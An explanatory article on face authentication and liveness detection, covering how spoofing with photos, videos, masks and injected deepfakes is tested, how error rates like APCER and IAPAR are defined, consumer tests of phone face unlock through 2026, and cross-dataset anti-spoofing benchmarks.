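# Face spoofing, liveness detection and what certification tests predict: lessons for AI robustness

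## How face authentication and liveness detection work

Face authentication confirms a person's identity from their face. People use it to unlock phones, open bank accounts from home and pass through automated border gates. Engineers have studied face recognition since the 1960s, and it is now one of the most widely deployed kinds of biometrics (recognising people by bodily or behavioural traits), according to *Introduction to Presentation Attack Detection in Face Biometrics and Recent Advances* (Hernandez-Ortega, Fierrez and colleagues, 2021).

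A face, unlike a password, is not a secret. Anyone can photograph one from a distance, and many people have put pictures of their own online. Software that only compares faces may well accept a photograph that a human guard would spot at once, so face authentication has two parts. Face matching compares a captured face with an enrolled one, or with the photo on an identity document, to decide whether they belong to the same person. Liveness detection decides whether the camera sees a living person who is present or an artefact, such as a print, a screen or a mask. Standards writers call it presentation attack detection, or PAD. Hernandez-Ortega and colleagues use "liveness detection" only for PAD methods that measure signs of life, but the term commonly covers the whole function.

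Vendors sell face authentication and liveness detection, and laboratories test and certify both. A headline error rate leaves out details that affect how well a passed test predicts resistance to real attackers, including where in the system the testers attacked.

### One attempt, from camera to decision

Biometric systems of every kind share the same stages, which ISO/IEC's international standard *Information technology — Biometric performance testing and reporting* (2021) describes as data capture, signal processing, data storage, comparison and decision. At enrolment the system captures the user's face and stores a reference, which is usually a set of numbers extracted from the image and sometimes the image itself. At each later attempt the system captures a new image, extracts the same kind of numbers and computes how similar the two sets are. If the similarity clears a threshold, the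 system treats the faces as a match. Liveness detection adds its own score and threshold. The two checks can run in either order, but an attempt succeeds only if it passes both.

According to Apple, Face ID, the face unlock on its phones, first confirms that an attentive face is in front of the camera. The camera then projects thousands of infrared dots and reads them back to produce a depth map of the face and a flat infrared image. The phone digitally signs this data and sends it to the Secure Enclave, a protected part of the hardware, where a neural network turns it into a mathematical representation and compares that with the one from enrolment. To counter fakes, the camera randomises the order of its captures and projects a random pattern specific to that device.

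The FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025), the rulebook of an industry body that certifies sign-in technology, distinguishes an attempt, which ends in one comparison, from a transaction, which may contain several attempts and ends in an accept or a reject. A phone might allow five transactions before it falls back to a PIN, and an attacker can use all five. If an artefact such as a mask had a 20% chance of being accepted in each transaction, and the transactions were independent, the attacker would have about a 67% chance of succeeding at least once. This figure is only a rough guide because real transactions are not independent. A mask that fails once will often fail again for the same reason.

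### Who controls the camera

When people unlock their own phones, the face data never leaves the device, which the FIDO Alliance calls local mode. The owner enrolled the reference on the same camera, and the phone's maker chose that camera and wrote the software behind it. An attacker must physically have the victim's phone and get past a sensor the attacker did not choose.

When someone proves their identity to a bank or government from home, the system has no enrolled face to compare against, so it uses the photo from an identity document. *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios* (Howard, Plesh and colleagues, 2026) divides such a system into three parts: one checks that the document is genuine, one matches a selfie to the document's photo, and one does liveness detection. The document's photo comes from either a picture of the document or a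 digital image read from its chip, and the FIDO Alliance requires separate tests for the two because their quality differs.

When a bank checks a face remotely, the applicant controls the camera and may be the attacker. The bank receives data from a phone or laptop it knows little about, and no clerk is present to notice a rubber mask. The framework part of ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection* (2023) gives this as the reason biometrics have seen limited use in unsupervised settings such as collection over untrusted networks.

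### Where attacks enter

Hernandez-Ortega and colleagues identify seven points at which someone can attack a biometric system. Presentation attacks target only the sensor, so the attacker needs no access to the rest of the system. The cheapest and most common method is to show the camera a printed or displayed photo. A replayed video costs little more and adds blinking and movement. A realistic mask is rarer because it takes more skill, more money and more images of the victim, but it reproduces the shape of the face and can therefore get past a depth check.

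An injection attack bypasses the camera and feeds images or video into the software behind it. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10* (Ngan, Grother and Hom, 2023), a test report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), identifies personal devices as a particular concern because software on them cannot readily distinguish a virtual camera from a physical one. Remote authentication is exposed to this attack because the party relying on the image does not control the device that produced it.

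A deepfake video, in which software puts one person's face on another's, is a presentation attack when it is shown to the camera on a tablet. The FIDO Alliance added this kind of attack to its tests in 2023. The same video is an injection attack when it is fed in behind the camera. NIST, in its guidelines on identity proofing, gives the example of a deepfake video that impersonates the person on a stolen driver's licence. The ISO/IEC standard on presentation attacks covers only what happens at the capture device, so a good score under it does not measure resistance to injection. A separate specification, *Biometric data injection attack detection*, covers injection.

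Attackers may also have different goals. In impersonation, they try to pass as a particular other person, for instance to get into that person's account. In evasion, they try to avoid being recognised as themselves, for instance to get past a watchlist or to enrol again under a new name. Anyone who passes as someone else also avoids being recognised, so Ngan and colleagues reused their impersonation artefacts in the evasion test. Evasion doesn't require impersonation, since a surgical mask may hide a face without resembling anyone else's. Impersonation is the main concern for phone unlock and remote identity checks.

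### Kinds of liveness check

Passive checks analyze only the captured image or video, often without the user noticing. Active checks either prompt the user to perform an action, such as blinking or turning the head, or change the capture conditions, for example by flashing light at the face. Unlike a still photo, a recorded video can show a blink, so an active check is stronger when the attacker cannot predict the prompt.

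Checks also differ in the equipment they need. Software checks work on ordinary images and can run on a server long after the capture. They are the only option for a passport office that receives a portrait taken in a shop. Hardware checks use signals from dedicated sensors, such as near-infrared light or the time light takes to return from the face. They need a device that the operator controls or at least can configure, so a bank that accepts selfies from any webcam cannot use most of them.

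Active and passive liveness detection overlap in practice. Face ID seems passive because it does not ask the user to turn or blink, but it projects its own light and varies the pattern.

### Three error rates

Suppose that the liveness software gives every presentation a score between −1 and +1, with higher scores for presentations that look more like attacks. Ngan and colleagues used this scale. The operator sets a threshold T, and the software rejects any presentation that scores T or more. Two error rates follow:

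BPCER(T) = (genuine presentations with score ≥ T) ÷ (all genuine presentations)

APCER(T) = (attacks of one type with score < T) ÷ (all attacks of that type)

BPCER, the bona fide presentation classification error rate, is the share of real users that liveness detection rejects. APCER, the attack presentation classification error rate, is the share of attacks of one type that it accepts as genuine. An attack type, or species, is a class of artefacts made in the same way, such as printed photos or silicone masks. When the software failed to process an image, Ngan and colleagues counted it as a detected attack. This raises BPCER if the image was genuine and lowers APCER if it was an attack.

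The third rate concerns the whole system, matching included. If the matcher accepts similarity scores of M or more, then for a single attempt:

IAPAR(T, M) = (impersonation attacks of one type with liveness score < T and similarity ≥ M) ÷ (all impersonation attacks of that type)

The impostor attack presentation accept rate (IAPAR) can never exceed APCER for the same attacks and settings, because an attack counts toward IAPAR only if it passes liveness detection. The gap can be large, since a mask that passes the liveness check but looks little like the victim adds to APCER and not to IAPAR. A low IAPAR may therefore mean that liveness detection is good, or that the testers made poor likenesses, in which case better masks would raise it.

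These measures differ from the false accept rate (FAR), which makers of face unlock tend to advertise. FAR measures how often the system accepts a different person who presents their own face. The FIDO Alliance notes that it gives no information about dedicated attacks.

### Moving the threshold

Moving the threshold to reduce one liveness error generally increases the other. In an invented example, ten genuine users score −0.9, −0.9, −0.8, −0.8, −0.7, −0.6, −0.5, −0.3, 0.0 and 0.4, and ten attacks of one type score −0.4, −0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9. The two sets of scores overlap, so no threshold separates them perfectly.

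| Threshold T | Genuine users rejected (BPCER) | Attacks accepted (APCER) |
|---|---|---|
| −0.45 | 30% | 0% |
| −0.2 | 20% | 10% |
| 0.1 | 10% | 20% |
| 0.45 | 0% | 40% |

All four rows use the same software and differ only in the operator's choice. An APCER quoted without its BPCER is therefore almost uninformative, because a system that rejects everybody has an APCER of zero.

Where to set T depends on the consequences of each error. At an airport gate with 100,000 travellers a day, a BPCER of 1% sends 1,000 honest people to an officer, while attacks are rare. Ngan and colleagues suggest that such an operator fix BPCER at a level its staff can handle and accept the resulting APCER. For access to a bank account, they suggest fixing APCER and accepting the resulting BPCER, because a missed attack is expensive and a rejected customer can try again. They therefore report both APCER at a BPCER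 of 1% and BPCER at an APCER of 1%. The second figure can be misleading when testers calculate it separately for each attack type, because each type then gets its own threshold, while a deployed system normally has to use one threshold for all attacks.

### Why results come per attack type

Suppose a laboratory presents 100 printed photos and 100 masks to a system, which accepts none of the photos and 20 of the masks. The error rate is 0% for photos and 20% for masks, but 10% when all 200 attacks are pooled.

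The pooled rate of 10% doesn't match the risk from either kind of attacker. An attacker who knows about the masks will use one and have a one-in-five chance of success, while an attacker who has only a printer will, on this evidence, usually fail. The pooled rate also depends on how many attacks of each type the testers presented. With 900 photos and the same 100 masks, and the same results per type, it would have been 2% for the same system. For security, the relevant figure is the 20% rate for masks, the type of attack that succeeded most often.

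The testing part of ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection* (2023) defines APCER and IAPAR as rates for a single species of attack, and a companion metric takes the rate for the most successful species at a given level of attacker skill and resources. The standard gives an example in which ten attack types are each presented 100 times. One system detects every attack of nine types and none of the tenth, an average of 90%. Another detects 85% of every type. The first system is less secure despite its higher average, because anyone who finds the tenth type can get in every time. If something kept attackers from using that type, the first system would be more secure.

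Pooled rates are still somewhat useful as an extra condition. For remote identity verification, the FIDO Alliance caps both the rate for each species and the pooled rate across all species.

Splitting results by attack type leaves fewer trials for each type, so each measured rate is less certain. If the trials were independent, zero successes in 100 photo attacks would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 3% at 95% confidence, and 20 successes in 100 mask attacks with a true rate of roughly 13% to 29%. Both ranges are probably too narrow, since 100 presentations of a handful of masks amount to fewer than 100 independent trials. ISO/IEC similarly notes that uncertainty depends on the number of artefacts and of individuals.

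For ordinary matching, testers can recruit people who resemble the eventual users, and the error rates should carry over to those users. They can't assemble a representative sample of attacks, however much data they collect, because the list of possible artefacts is open-ended. ISO/IEC therefore warns against applying the rates from one set of artefacts to another. It adds that a rate above zero proves only that the attack can work, and that a more skilled tester might get a higher rate.

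### Technology, scenario and operational tests

Three kinds of test produce these numbers, and they differ in how much of the real system they include.

A technology test runs all the software on the same stored images, which makes comparisons fair. It can easily cover tens of thousands of images. Ngan and colleagues chose this method and kept the images on NIST's computers, where developers couldn't access them. But with no live camera or user, a technology test can't evaluate active checks, such as asking the user to turn their head, or most hardware checks. ISO/IEC also warns that if a system has special sensors, data collected on an earlier configuration may be useless after even a slight change in hardware or software.

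A scenario test puts volunteers in front of a complete system in a simulated application. It captures real behaviour, such as holding the phone too low or sitting in a dark room. It costs more and is harder to repeat, and it covers only the attack artefacts that the testers made. Some tests mix the methods. Howard and colleagues had volunteers take selfies on three models of phone in different lighting, then ran commercial liveness software on the stored pictures. They measured only BPCER, so their results cover honest users but not how many attacks the software would have caught. Laboratory conformance tests also use volunteers, and they have pass marks.

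An operational test measures a system in real use, with its real population. It is probably the best evidence about rejected customers and waiting times, but it is weak evidence about attacks. If a bank approves a forged applicant, its records show a new customer, and the attack is not counted unless somebody later reports the fraud. Rejections are ambiguous too, because the operator often cannot tell a thwarted attacker from an honest person in bad light. The operational evaluation part of ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric performance testing and reporting* (2012) excludes vulnerability testing. An operator can have its own testers attack the live system with artefacts and record every outcome, but this covers only the attacks the testers thought to try.

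## Phone and laptop face unlock, from printed photos to depth cameras

Most of what the public knows about how well personal devices resist fake faces comes from tests in which a computer magazine, a security firm, university researchers and consumer groups tried to fool products already on sale. Makers responded to some of the successful attacks by adding a check and to others by adding a warning to the setup menu. Twenty-four years after the first of these tests, a photo of the owner still unlocked most of the phones that two consumer groups tested.

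### A webcam and a live check

In 2002 the German computer magazine c't tried to get past eleven biometric login products for PCs. eWeek's *Body Check* (2002) is the authorised English reprint of the c't report. Most of the products read fingerprints. Only FaceVACS-Logon, from the Dresden firm Cognitec, used faces, and it worked with an ordinary webcam.

In its basic mode, the product only matched faces. The testers first showed the webcam face images that the software had left unencrypted on the PC, and most worked on the first try. But an attacker who could read those files would already have access to the machine, so the testers moved to a more realistic case. They secretly photographed an authorised user three times with a simple digital camera and showed the pictures to the webcam on a laptop screen, and two pictures were enough to get in.

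Cognitec had anticipated photo attacks with an optional setting called Live-Check, which looked for the movement of a solid head. With it switched on, every still picture failed, but the software seldom recognised registered users straight away, which made it more annoying to use. The testers then filmed a user moving their head slightly from side to side and played the clip to the webcam, and the software let them in. They thought the check did only simple 3D calculations and accepted small movements as proof of a live person. The photo and video attacks required only a camera and a laptop.

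The testers got past nine of the eleven products and gave up on the other two, which barely recognised registered users. They judged the products closer to toys than to serious security. The makers replied that they had not designed any of them for high-security use, and some complained that the testers had used unusual high-tech methods.

The magazine also explained why buyers had not learned about the risk of spoofing from the industry's own figures. Manufacturers published false acceptance and false rejection rates that they had measured themselves, but a false acceptance rate measures how often a stranger matches by chance, and an attacker would not rely on that. A German research institute and the federal information security agency had looked for loopholes in specific products the year before, but the results were never published. The magazine blamed pressure from the manufacturers.

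### Face login on laptops

By 2008 Lenovo, Asus and Toshiba were selling laptops that let the owner log in by looking at the built-in camera, each with the company's own software. The Vietnamese security firm Bkis found that altered photos of the owner could get past all three companies' software. According to its advisory (Bkis, 2008), the firm notified the makers on 20 November 2008 and published on 8 December, rating the flaw critical.

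The photos cost next to nothing. Nguyen (2009), in *Your face is NOT your password*, a talk at the Black Hat security conference, listed video chats, social media and long-lens cameras as sources. Nguyen gave success rates only as high, medium or low. When the attacker could try many altered pictures, the rate was high against all three makers' laptops. Otherwise, it was high against Lenovo, medium against Asus and low against Toshiba. A tester who showed each laptop a few photos might therefore have passed Toshiba's, even though an attacker who tried many altered ones could still have got in.

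The makers already knew about photo attacks. Nguyen told eWeek (*Black Hat Shines Light on Security Vulnerabilities for Lenovo, Apple and Others*) that they had modified their software to reduce the weakness but had not removed it. Bkis advised them to drop the feature and tell customers to stop using it, but none had officially replied by the time of the talk. Lenovo's product has its own entry, *CVE-2009-0655*, in MITRE's public catalogue of software flaws. The entry describes someone near the laptop logging in to a Windows account with a plain image of its user.

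Nguyen also claimed that nobody could fix the flaw. That may have been true of software judging pictures from the cameras of the time, which had 0.3 to 2 megapixels, but later phones showed that the claim was too strong for face login in general.

### Blinks and rendered faces

Google added face unlock to Android phones with version 4.0 in 2011. The feature compared the front camera's picture with the enrolled one, and Google warned during setup that it was less secure than a PIN and that someone who looked like the owner might be able to unlock the phone. People soon showed that a photo of the owner on another phone's screen could also unlock it. In 2012, Android 4.1 added an optional blink check, which people got past with photos edited so that the eyes appeared to close.

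The blink check relied on fakes being unable to move their eyes. Hernandez-Ortega and colleagues describe attacks that use edited photos, video, or photographic masks with eye holes through which the attacker blinks. They warn that a system that resists photos may still be weak against video, and suggest prompts that the attacker cannot predict.

In *Virtual U*, Xu, Price and colleagues (2016) attacked checks of this kind. They built a 3D model of each volunteer's face from photos and displayed it on a phone in virtual reality. The face could blink or smile on request, and its appearance changed as a real face's would when the camera moved. They tested the attack on five commercial face login systems with 20 volunteers. Models built from one good indoor photo of each volunteer got past all five systems, while models built from photos found online got past four, at success rates between 55%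 and 85%.

The attack used free photos and an ordinary smartphone as the display, so it mainly required skill in computer graphics. The study was small, with twenty volunteers, and it tested five apps rather than the unlock systems built into phones. Still, it showed that movement was not a reliable sign of life. Xu and colleagues concluded that systems relying on colour images and camera motion would remain open to such attacks unless they added another source of data that an attacker could not reproduce.

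### Infrared and depth

Apple's Face ID, introduced with the iPhone X in 2017, added a depth map, which shows that a print or screen is flat however good the likeness. Face ID also varies its captures and projected patterns, which makes a recording harder to reuse. Apple says it trained a separate neural network to spot and resist spoofing with photos and masks. The phone requires the passcode after five failed matches, so an attacker cannot keep trying variations, as Bkis could on the laptops.

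*„Entsperren per Gesicht“ ungleich Face ID* (Olma, 2026) gives Apple's best-known figure for Face ID, a 1 in 1,000,000 probability of false authentication, compared with 1 in 50,000 for Touch ID, Apple's fingerprint reader. Both are false accept rates, which do not measure resistance to spoofing. c't had found this kind of number unhelpful in 2002.

Masks were the next fake to try, since a realistic one can get past a depth check. Sophos noted that some researchers claimed to have beaten Face ID with a naturalistic 3D mask within days of the iPhone X's appearance. The claim came from Bkav, the Vietnamese firm behind Bkis. It released a video of the phone being unlocked with a mask made partly by 3D printing and partly from flat printed images, and said the materials cost about $150.

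How much the video proved is open to dispute. Bkav had scanned a cooperating person's face at close range, which a thief could not easily do, and it did not publish a count of failed attempts. Face ID can also update its stored data when a near miss is followed by the correct passcode, so someone who typed the passcode between tries could gradually teach the phone to accept the mask. Bkav said that it had followed a strict rule against using the passcode while making the mask. Even if Bkav's account is accurate, the demonstration gives no success rate and makes it likely only that a mask could work against one particular face. Bkav itself thought that the people at risk were billionaires and political leaders rather than ordinary users.

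Sophos reported that wax heads of a kind that Face ID resisted could apparently fool even quite expensive Android phones.

### Consumer groups and the printed photo

In January 2019 the Dutch consumers' association, Consumentenbond, reported that a good portrait photo had unlocked 42 of 110 phones. WeLiveSecurity (2019) noted that the group published little about its methods. Consumentenbond counted versions of the same phone with different SIM or storage options separately, and some phones, mostly from LG, failed only on a looser setting. Most of the phones that failed were cheap, but Computable also lists Huawei's P20 Pro and Sony's Xperia XZ2 among the failures.

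The British consumer organisation Which? reported a similar result in May 2023 in *Smartphones have face recognition that can be easily spoofed with 2D photo*. It tested 48 phones sent to its laboratory since August 2022, and 19 unlocked when shown a photo printed on plain paper with an office printer. The phones that failed cost between £89.99 and £949.99.

Both groups have since published larger totals. Speight, in *Why using face unlock on a phone could be risking your data*, reports that a printed photo fooled 133 of the 208 phones Which? has tested since October 2022. The newest count, from Consumentenbond in July 2026, covers 133 phones tested since June 2023 and still on sale. A photo unlocked 92 of them, according to NL Times' *Dutch watchdog finds most smartphones can be unlocked with just a picture* (2026).

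| Tester and date of report | Phones tested | Phones a photo opened | Share | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumentenbond, January 2019 | 110 | 42 | 38% | WeLiveSecurity |
| Which?, May 2023 | 48 | 19 | 40% | Which? |
| Which?, spring 2026 | 208 | 133 | 64% | Speight |
| Consumentenbond, July 2026 | 133 | 92 | 69% | NL Times |

The shares have risen, but this is weak evidence that any given maker's software got worse, because the groups choose which models to test and the mix changes from year to year. Which?'s failure rate was 53% in 2023, 72% in 2024 and 63% in 2025. Consumentenbond's comparable figure from three years before was 43%. The totals also count a model that sold badly as much as a bestseller. Some models, such as the OnePlus 15, failed in both groups' tests, so the totals overlap.

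The test rounds show that the problem is widespread and affects expensive phones too. The phones that failed Consumentenbond's tests include a €1,300 Oppo and the €1,250 Samsung S25 Ultra. Only Apple and Google had secure face unlock on every device it tested. Motorola had 19 models that failed, Oppo 18 and Redmi 16.

A phone that fails these tests would probably fail in real life too, since a thief can print a photo as easily as a laboratory can. A pass is much less informative because it covers only the cheapest type of attack, and a video or a mask might still fool the phone. Even with printed photos, one tester's pass may not predict another's result. Nokia told Which? in 2023 that its own tests with printed pictures had found no problem, but Which? had unlocked two Nokia models that way. The photos, the lighting or the number of tries could explain the difference.

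### What a weak face unlock may authorise

Android limits what a weak face unlock can do. Google's compatibility rules sort biometric systems into three classes, partly by how often a fake gets through. This rate resembles IAPAR because a fake counts only if it passes the whole unlock. The limits below follow Which?'s account of the rules in 2023, with Class 2 covering the range between the other two.

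| Class | Share of fakes accepted | What it can authorise |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | At most 7% | Phone unlock, app sign-in and larger Google Wallet payments |
| 2 | Between 7% and 20% | Phone unlock, and sign-in to apps whose developers accept this class |
| 1 | 20% or more | Phone unlock, but no sign-in or confirmation in other companies' apps |

An attacker with a suitable fake and five tries would have about a 30% chance of opening a system exactly at the 7% limit if the tries were independent, which they seldom are.

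Google told Which? that phone makers alone place their products in these classes and are responsible for meeting the requirements. Which? suspected that all the phones it had fooled in 2023 belonged in Class 1, because photos opened them easily and repeatedly, but only Nokia confirmed this for its models. Which? also compared its results with a limit of 1 in 50,000 in a voluntary European standard, but that figure is probably a false accept rate rather than a limit on fakes.

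The class limits do seem to protect money. Speight reports that most UK banking apps, and Google Wallet, detect low-security face unlock and require a fingerprint or PIN instead. In 2023 Google allowed a limited number of contactless payments of up to £45 in the UK without any unlocking, and required Class 3 for larger payments.

A thief who opens the home screen with a photo can still read messages, look through the photo gallery, and see which shops the owner uses and the last four digits of their bank cards in Google Wallet. Email is probably the most serious exposure, because many other services send password resets there. A lock that Android rates as fit only for convenience can therefore indirectly guard accounts that require much stronger protection.

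### Why flat cameras stayed

Cost is part of the explanation, because a depth system needs extra parts while every phone already has a front camera. Olma gives cost as the reason Apple left Face ID out of HomeView, a home device. But cost cannot explain why phones priced above €1,000 fail.

Another reason, judging by the makers' replies to Which?, is that they regard face unlock as a convenience and rely on another method for security. Samsung said its fingerprint reader offers the highest level of authentication. Motorola recommends a PIN, password or pattern for better security, and its phones require one after a restart or four idle hours. Fairphone said its system is Class 1, so Android doesn't allow it in financial apps. Honor said technical limits can leave 2D systems vulnerable to photos, videos and silicone masks, and recommended its "Pro" models, which have 3D face recognition, for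 anything sensitive.

Which? ranks ordinary flat face recognition above patterns and swipes as an unlock method, so an owner who would otherwise draw a pattern may lose no security by using it. But the argument depends on owners knowing which kind of face unlock they have, and many probably don't. Which? counts a warning as adequate only if the main setup process states clearly that a photo or a lookalike could open the phone. Xiaomi gave such warnings on 26 vulnerable models between 2023 and 2025. Motorola and OnePlus together sold 27 models without a warning that met this standard. OnePlus disputes this, citing a mandatory notice that says face unlock is less secure than a fingerprint or a numeric password and mentions lookalikes and objects.

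No law set a minimum standard for phone biometrics when Which? reported in 2023, so the main pressure on makers came from reviews. Which? withdrew its recommendations that year from every phone that a photo had fooled. By 2026 it was withholding recommendations only from fooled phones that lacked an adequate warning. Sandra Molenaar, Consumentenbond's director, is stricter and wants phones to have good face recognition or none.

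Google's recent phones cast doubt on Honor's argument about technical limits. The Pixel 8, 9 and 10 use a flat camera with machine learning, passed Which?'s photo tests and meet the Class 3 requirements. Samsung's Galaxy S26 series also passed, after photos had unlocked the S25 range. Better software can therefore stop printed photos without a depth sensor, but passing that test does not make a flat camera as secure as Face ID. Simons (2026), in *Apple brings camera-based Face ID to iPhone Duo*, calls camera-based unlock inherently less secure and notes that it fails in low light, including on Pixels.

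Apple's first foldable phone, the iPhone Duo, came out in October 2026 with a fingerprint reader and no Face ID. On 16 November, a test version of its software added face unlock using the ordinary flat front camera. According to iMore's *iPhone Duo gets face unlock in iOS 27.3 beta* (2026), it works only when the phone is closed and the owner has recently used a fingerprint or passcode. After about 45 minutes of inactivity, the phone requires a fingerprint again. The camera cannot authorise payments or fill in passwords.

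AppleInsider's *Apple's face unlock for iPhone Duo works well, avoids Android's issues* (2026) reports that a photo cannot trick the feature. Apple told the news site Gizmodo, which Olma quotes, that it lacks the protections of Face ID and Touch ID but is about as accurate as Touch ID's 1 in 50,000. That figure is again the chance that a stranger, rather than a fake, unlocks the device. iMore's editor worried that owners would assume the feature is as secure as Face ID because both unlock the phone with a glance.

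## Research benchmarks and the loss of accuracy on new data

Google's recent Pixel phones use a 2D camera to detect and reject printed photos, so software can learn to tell a real face from a picture of one. Researchers have worked on such software, called face anti-spoofing, since around 2010, and measure progress on public datasets of genuine and fake faces. Error rates on those datasets have fallen a long way, but the same software often does much worse on pictures from a different camera or on a different kind of fake.

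### What the software learns from

An anti-spoofing program is a classifier that takes an image or short video and returns a score for how genuine the face looks. A face detector usually crops the face first and shrinks it, often to 224 by 224 pixels. Engineers chose which features early programs measured, while newer programs use a neural network that learns features from labelled examples.

Both kinds can draw on several cues. *Face Presentation Attack Detection* (Yu, Zhao and Lei, 2022) describes these cues and their weaknesses. A print or screen loses some of the fine texture of skin and distorts its colours, and a picture of a screen often shows moiré, wavy bands that appear where the screen's pixel grid meets the camera's. These signs are visible only in a sharp picture, and very good prints and masks leave few of them. Programs can also check for depth and movement, but masks have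 depth and replayed videos move. A program with one ordinary camera has to estimate depth from shading and reflections. Skin also changes colour very slightly with each heartbeat. Masks mostly hide this signal, but head movements, bad light and poor video can hide it on a real face too, and a replayed video may still carry a faint trace of the victim's pulse.

Nothing in ordinary training forces a network to use any of these cues. For an image with label y (1 for genuine, 0 for an attack), to which the network gives a probability p of being genuine, the usual training loss is

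L = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

Training adjusts the network to make the loss L small across all the examples. Since L depends only on the label and the network's answer, the network can use any regularity that separates genuine users from attacks. If all the attacks in the training data show the edge of a tablet, or all the genuine videos come from one room, it can learn the edge or the room instead of the face. Yu and colleagues warn that networks easily pick up screen frames and backgrounds. A common remedy is to train the network to also produce a depth map, with the relief of a face for genuine users and zeros for prints and screens. This ties the decision to something physical, but it doesn't help against 3D masks.

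Some developers use the background on purpose. Raha and Chae (2025), in *Robust Face Liveness Detection for Biometric Authentication using Single Image*, crop some faces with a wide margin to include any paper or screen around the face. They report an average error of 2.7%, but only on their own recordings of 60 people, which they made indoors with a single model of tablet. They filmed some genuine users from 8 or 9 inches away but no attack from closer than 23 inches. The network might therefore have learned to rely partly on distance, and a test on recordings from the same setup could not reveal this.

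### What each public dataset added

The early datasets were small and included only print and screen attacks. Later ones added more people and cameras, as well as mask attacks. The counts below come from Yu and colleagues.

| Dataset | Year | People | Genuine / attack items | What it added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NUAA | 2010 | 15 | 5,105 / 7,509 images | Printed photos, flat and bent |
| Replay-Attack | 2012 | 50 | 200 / 1,000 videos | Photos and videos on phone and tablet screens |
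| CASIA-FASD | 2012 | 50 | 150 / 450 videos | Three levels of image quality, and photos with the eyes cut out |
| OULU-NPU | 2017 | 55 | 720 / 2,880 videos | Fixed tests for new lighting, new attack devices and new phones |
| SiW | 2018 | 165 | 1,320 / 3,300 videos | More people, sharper video and tests on unseen attack media |
| CelebA-Spoof | 2020 | 10,177 | 156,384 / 469,153 images | Scale, and paper masks |
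| HiFiMask | 2021 | 75 | 13,650 / 40,950 videos | Transparent, plaster and resin masks |

According to Howard and colleagues, SOTERIA (2024) aimed to cover a more diverse set of people and low-light conditions. New types of attack also keep appearing, and *Introducing Nylon Face Mask Attacks* (2025) presents a dataset of fabric masks for testing whether detectors generalise.

OULU-NPU was meant to include varied recording conditions in a single dataset. Its hardest test changes the lighting, the attack device and the phone at once, and NAS-FAS, a good network of the time, had an average error of only 2.9%. When researchers trained NAS-FAS on three datasets and tested it on a fourth, its error was 11.6% on Replay-Attack and 15.2% on CASIA-FASD. Planned variation within one laboratory's recordings apparently affected accuracy much less than the differences between laboratories did.

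### The first cross-dataset test

Before 2013, researchers typically introduced a face anti-spoofing method and tested it on a single dataset. That year, in *Can face anti-spoofing countermeasures work in a real world scenario?*, de Freitas Pereira, Anjos and colleagues trained each of three published methods on Replay-Attack or CASIA-FASD, then tested it on both. One method compared the movement of the face with that of the background, another analysed texture in still images, and the third analysed how texture changes over time.

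The measure was the half total error rate, which most of this research still uses:

HTER = (share of attacks accepted + share of genuine users rejected) ÷ 2

The researchers set the threshold on data from the training dataset and kept it when testing on the other dataset, as an operator would have to. A program that accepts everybody, rejects everybody or decides at random has a half total error rate (HTER) of 50%.

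| Method | Trained on | Error on the same dataset | Error on the other dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motion | Replay-Attack | 11.8% | 48.3% |
| Motion | CASIA-FASD | 30.3% | 50.3% |
| Texture | Replay-Attack | 15.5% | 57.9% |
| Texture | CASIA-FASD | 23.2% | 47.1% |
| Texture over time | Replay-Attack | 8.5% | 61.3% |
| Texture over time | CASIA-FASD | 23.8% | 50.6% |

On the other dataset, all three methods did about as well as guessing, and some did worse. The method with the lowest error rate within a dataset, 8.5%, had the highest error rate on the other one. De Freitas Pereira and colleagues concluded that both the methods and the datasets were strongly biased. Training on both datasets together cut the cross-dataset errors by about 40% on average, but they were still about 60% higher than when each method was trained and tested on one dataset.

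The datasets differ both in cameras and lighting and in their fakes, so the test could not separate these two causes. Only CASIA-FASD has bent photos and photos with the eyes cut out.

Deep networks reduced the loss of accuracy on new data unevenly. DC-CDN, one of the networks Yu and colleagues list, had an error of 6.0% when trained on CASIA-FASD and tested on Replay-Attack, but 30.1% when trained on Replay-Attack and tested on CASIA-FASD. CASIA-FASD is the smaller dataset, but its image quality varies more, which may have made it the better training set.

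### Train on three, test on the fourth

Researchers then settled on a standard protocol. They train a program on three of the datasets OULU-NPU, CASIA-FASD, Replay-Attack and MSU-MFSD (a 2014 dataset of 35 people), test it on the fourth, and repeat until each has been the test set. They then average the four errors. Methods designed to do well on this protocol are called domain generalisation methods, where a domain is the set of conditions common to the data in one dataset.

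Some of these methods train the network to produce features that do not reveal which dataset an image came from. Others hold back one of the three training datasets in each round and reward the network for doing well on it. MADDG, an early example from 2019, had error rates of 22.2% on Replay-Attack and 24.5% on CASIA-FASD. Later methods have much lower average error rates over all four tests.

| Method | Year | Average error | Reported by |
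|---|---|---|---|
| SSDG | 2020 | 11.3% | Feng and colleagues |
| SSAN | 2022 | 9.8% | Feng and colleagues |
| FLIP | 2023 | 3.0% | Feng and colleagues |
| GAC-FAS | 2024 | 6.5% | Feng and colleagues |
| I-FAS | 2025 | 1.3% | Feng and colleagues |
| Vision-only baseline | 2026 | 7.6% | Feng and colleagues |
| DIME | 2026 | 5.4% | *DIME* |
| DINOFAS | 2026 | 9.1% | Ibrahim and colleagues |

Most of the drop to 3% and below came from models trained on both images and text. FLIP matches a face against written descriptions of real and fake faces, and I-FAS adds a language model that writes a short explanation of its verdict. In *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Domain-Generalizable Face Anti-Spoofing*, Feng, Gallin-Martel and colleagues (2026) report that I-FAS has 3.1 billion parameters, while their own image-only model has 87 million. Much of the 2026 research aims for small models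 that perform nearly as well.

*DIME* (2026) starts from a network pretrained to reconstruct hidden parts of 20 million face images. *DINOFAS* (Ibrahim, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) is based on the observation that genuine faces look much alike across datasets while attacks vary widely. Its network turns each image into a vector of length one and measures the distance from a learned reference for a live face. The maximum distance is 2, and training pulls genuine faces below 0.5 and pushes attacks beyond 1.6. The network then classifies any image far from the reference as an attack, whatever the type.

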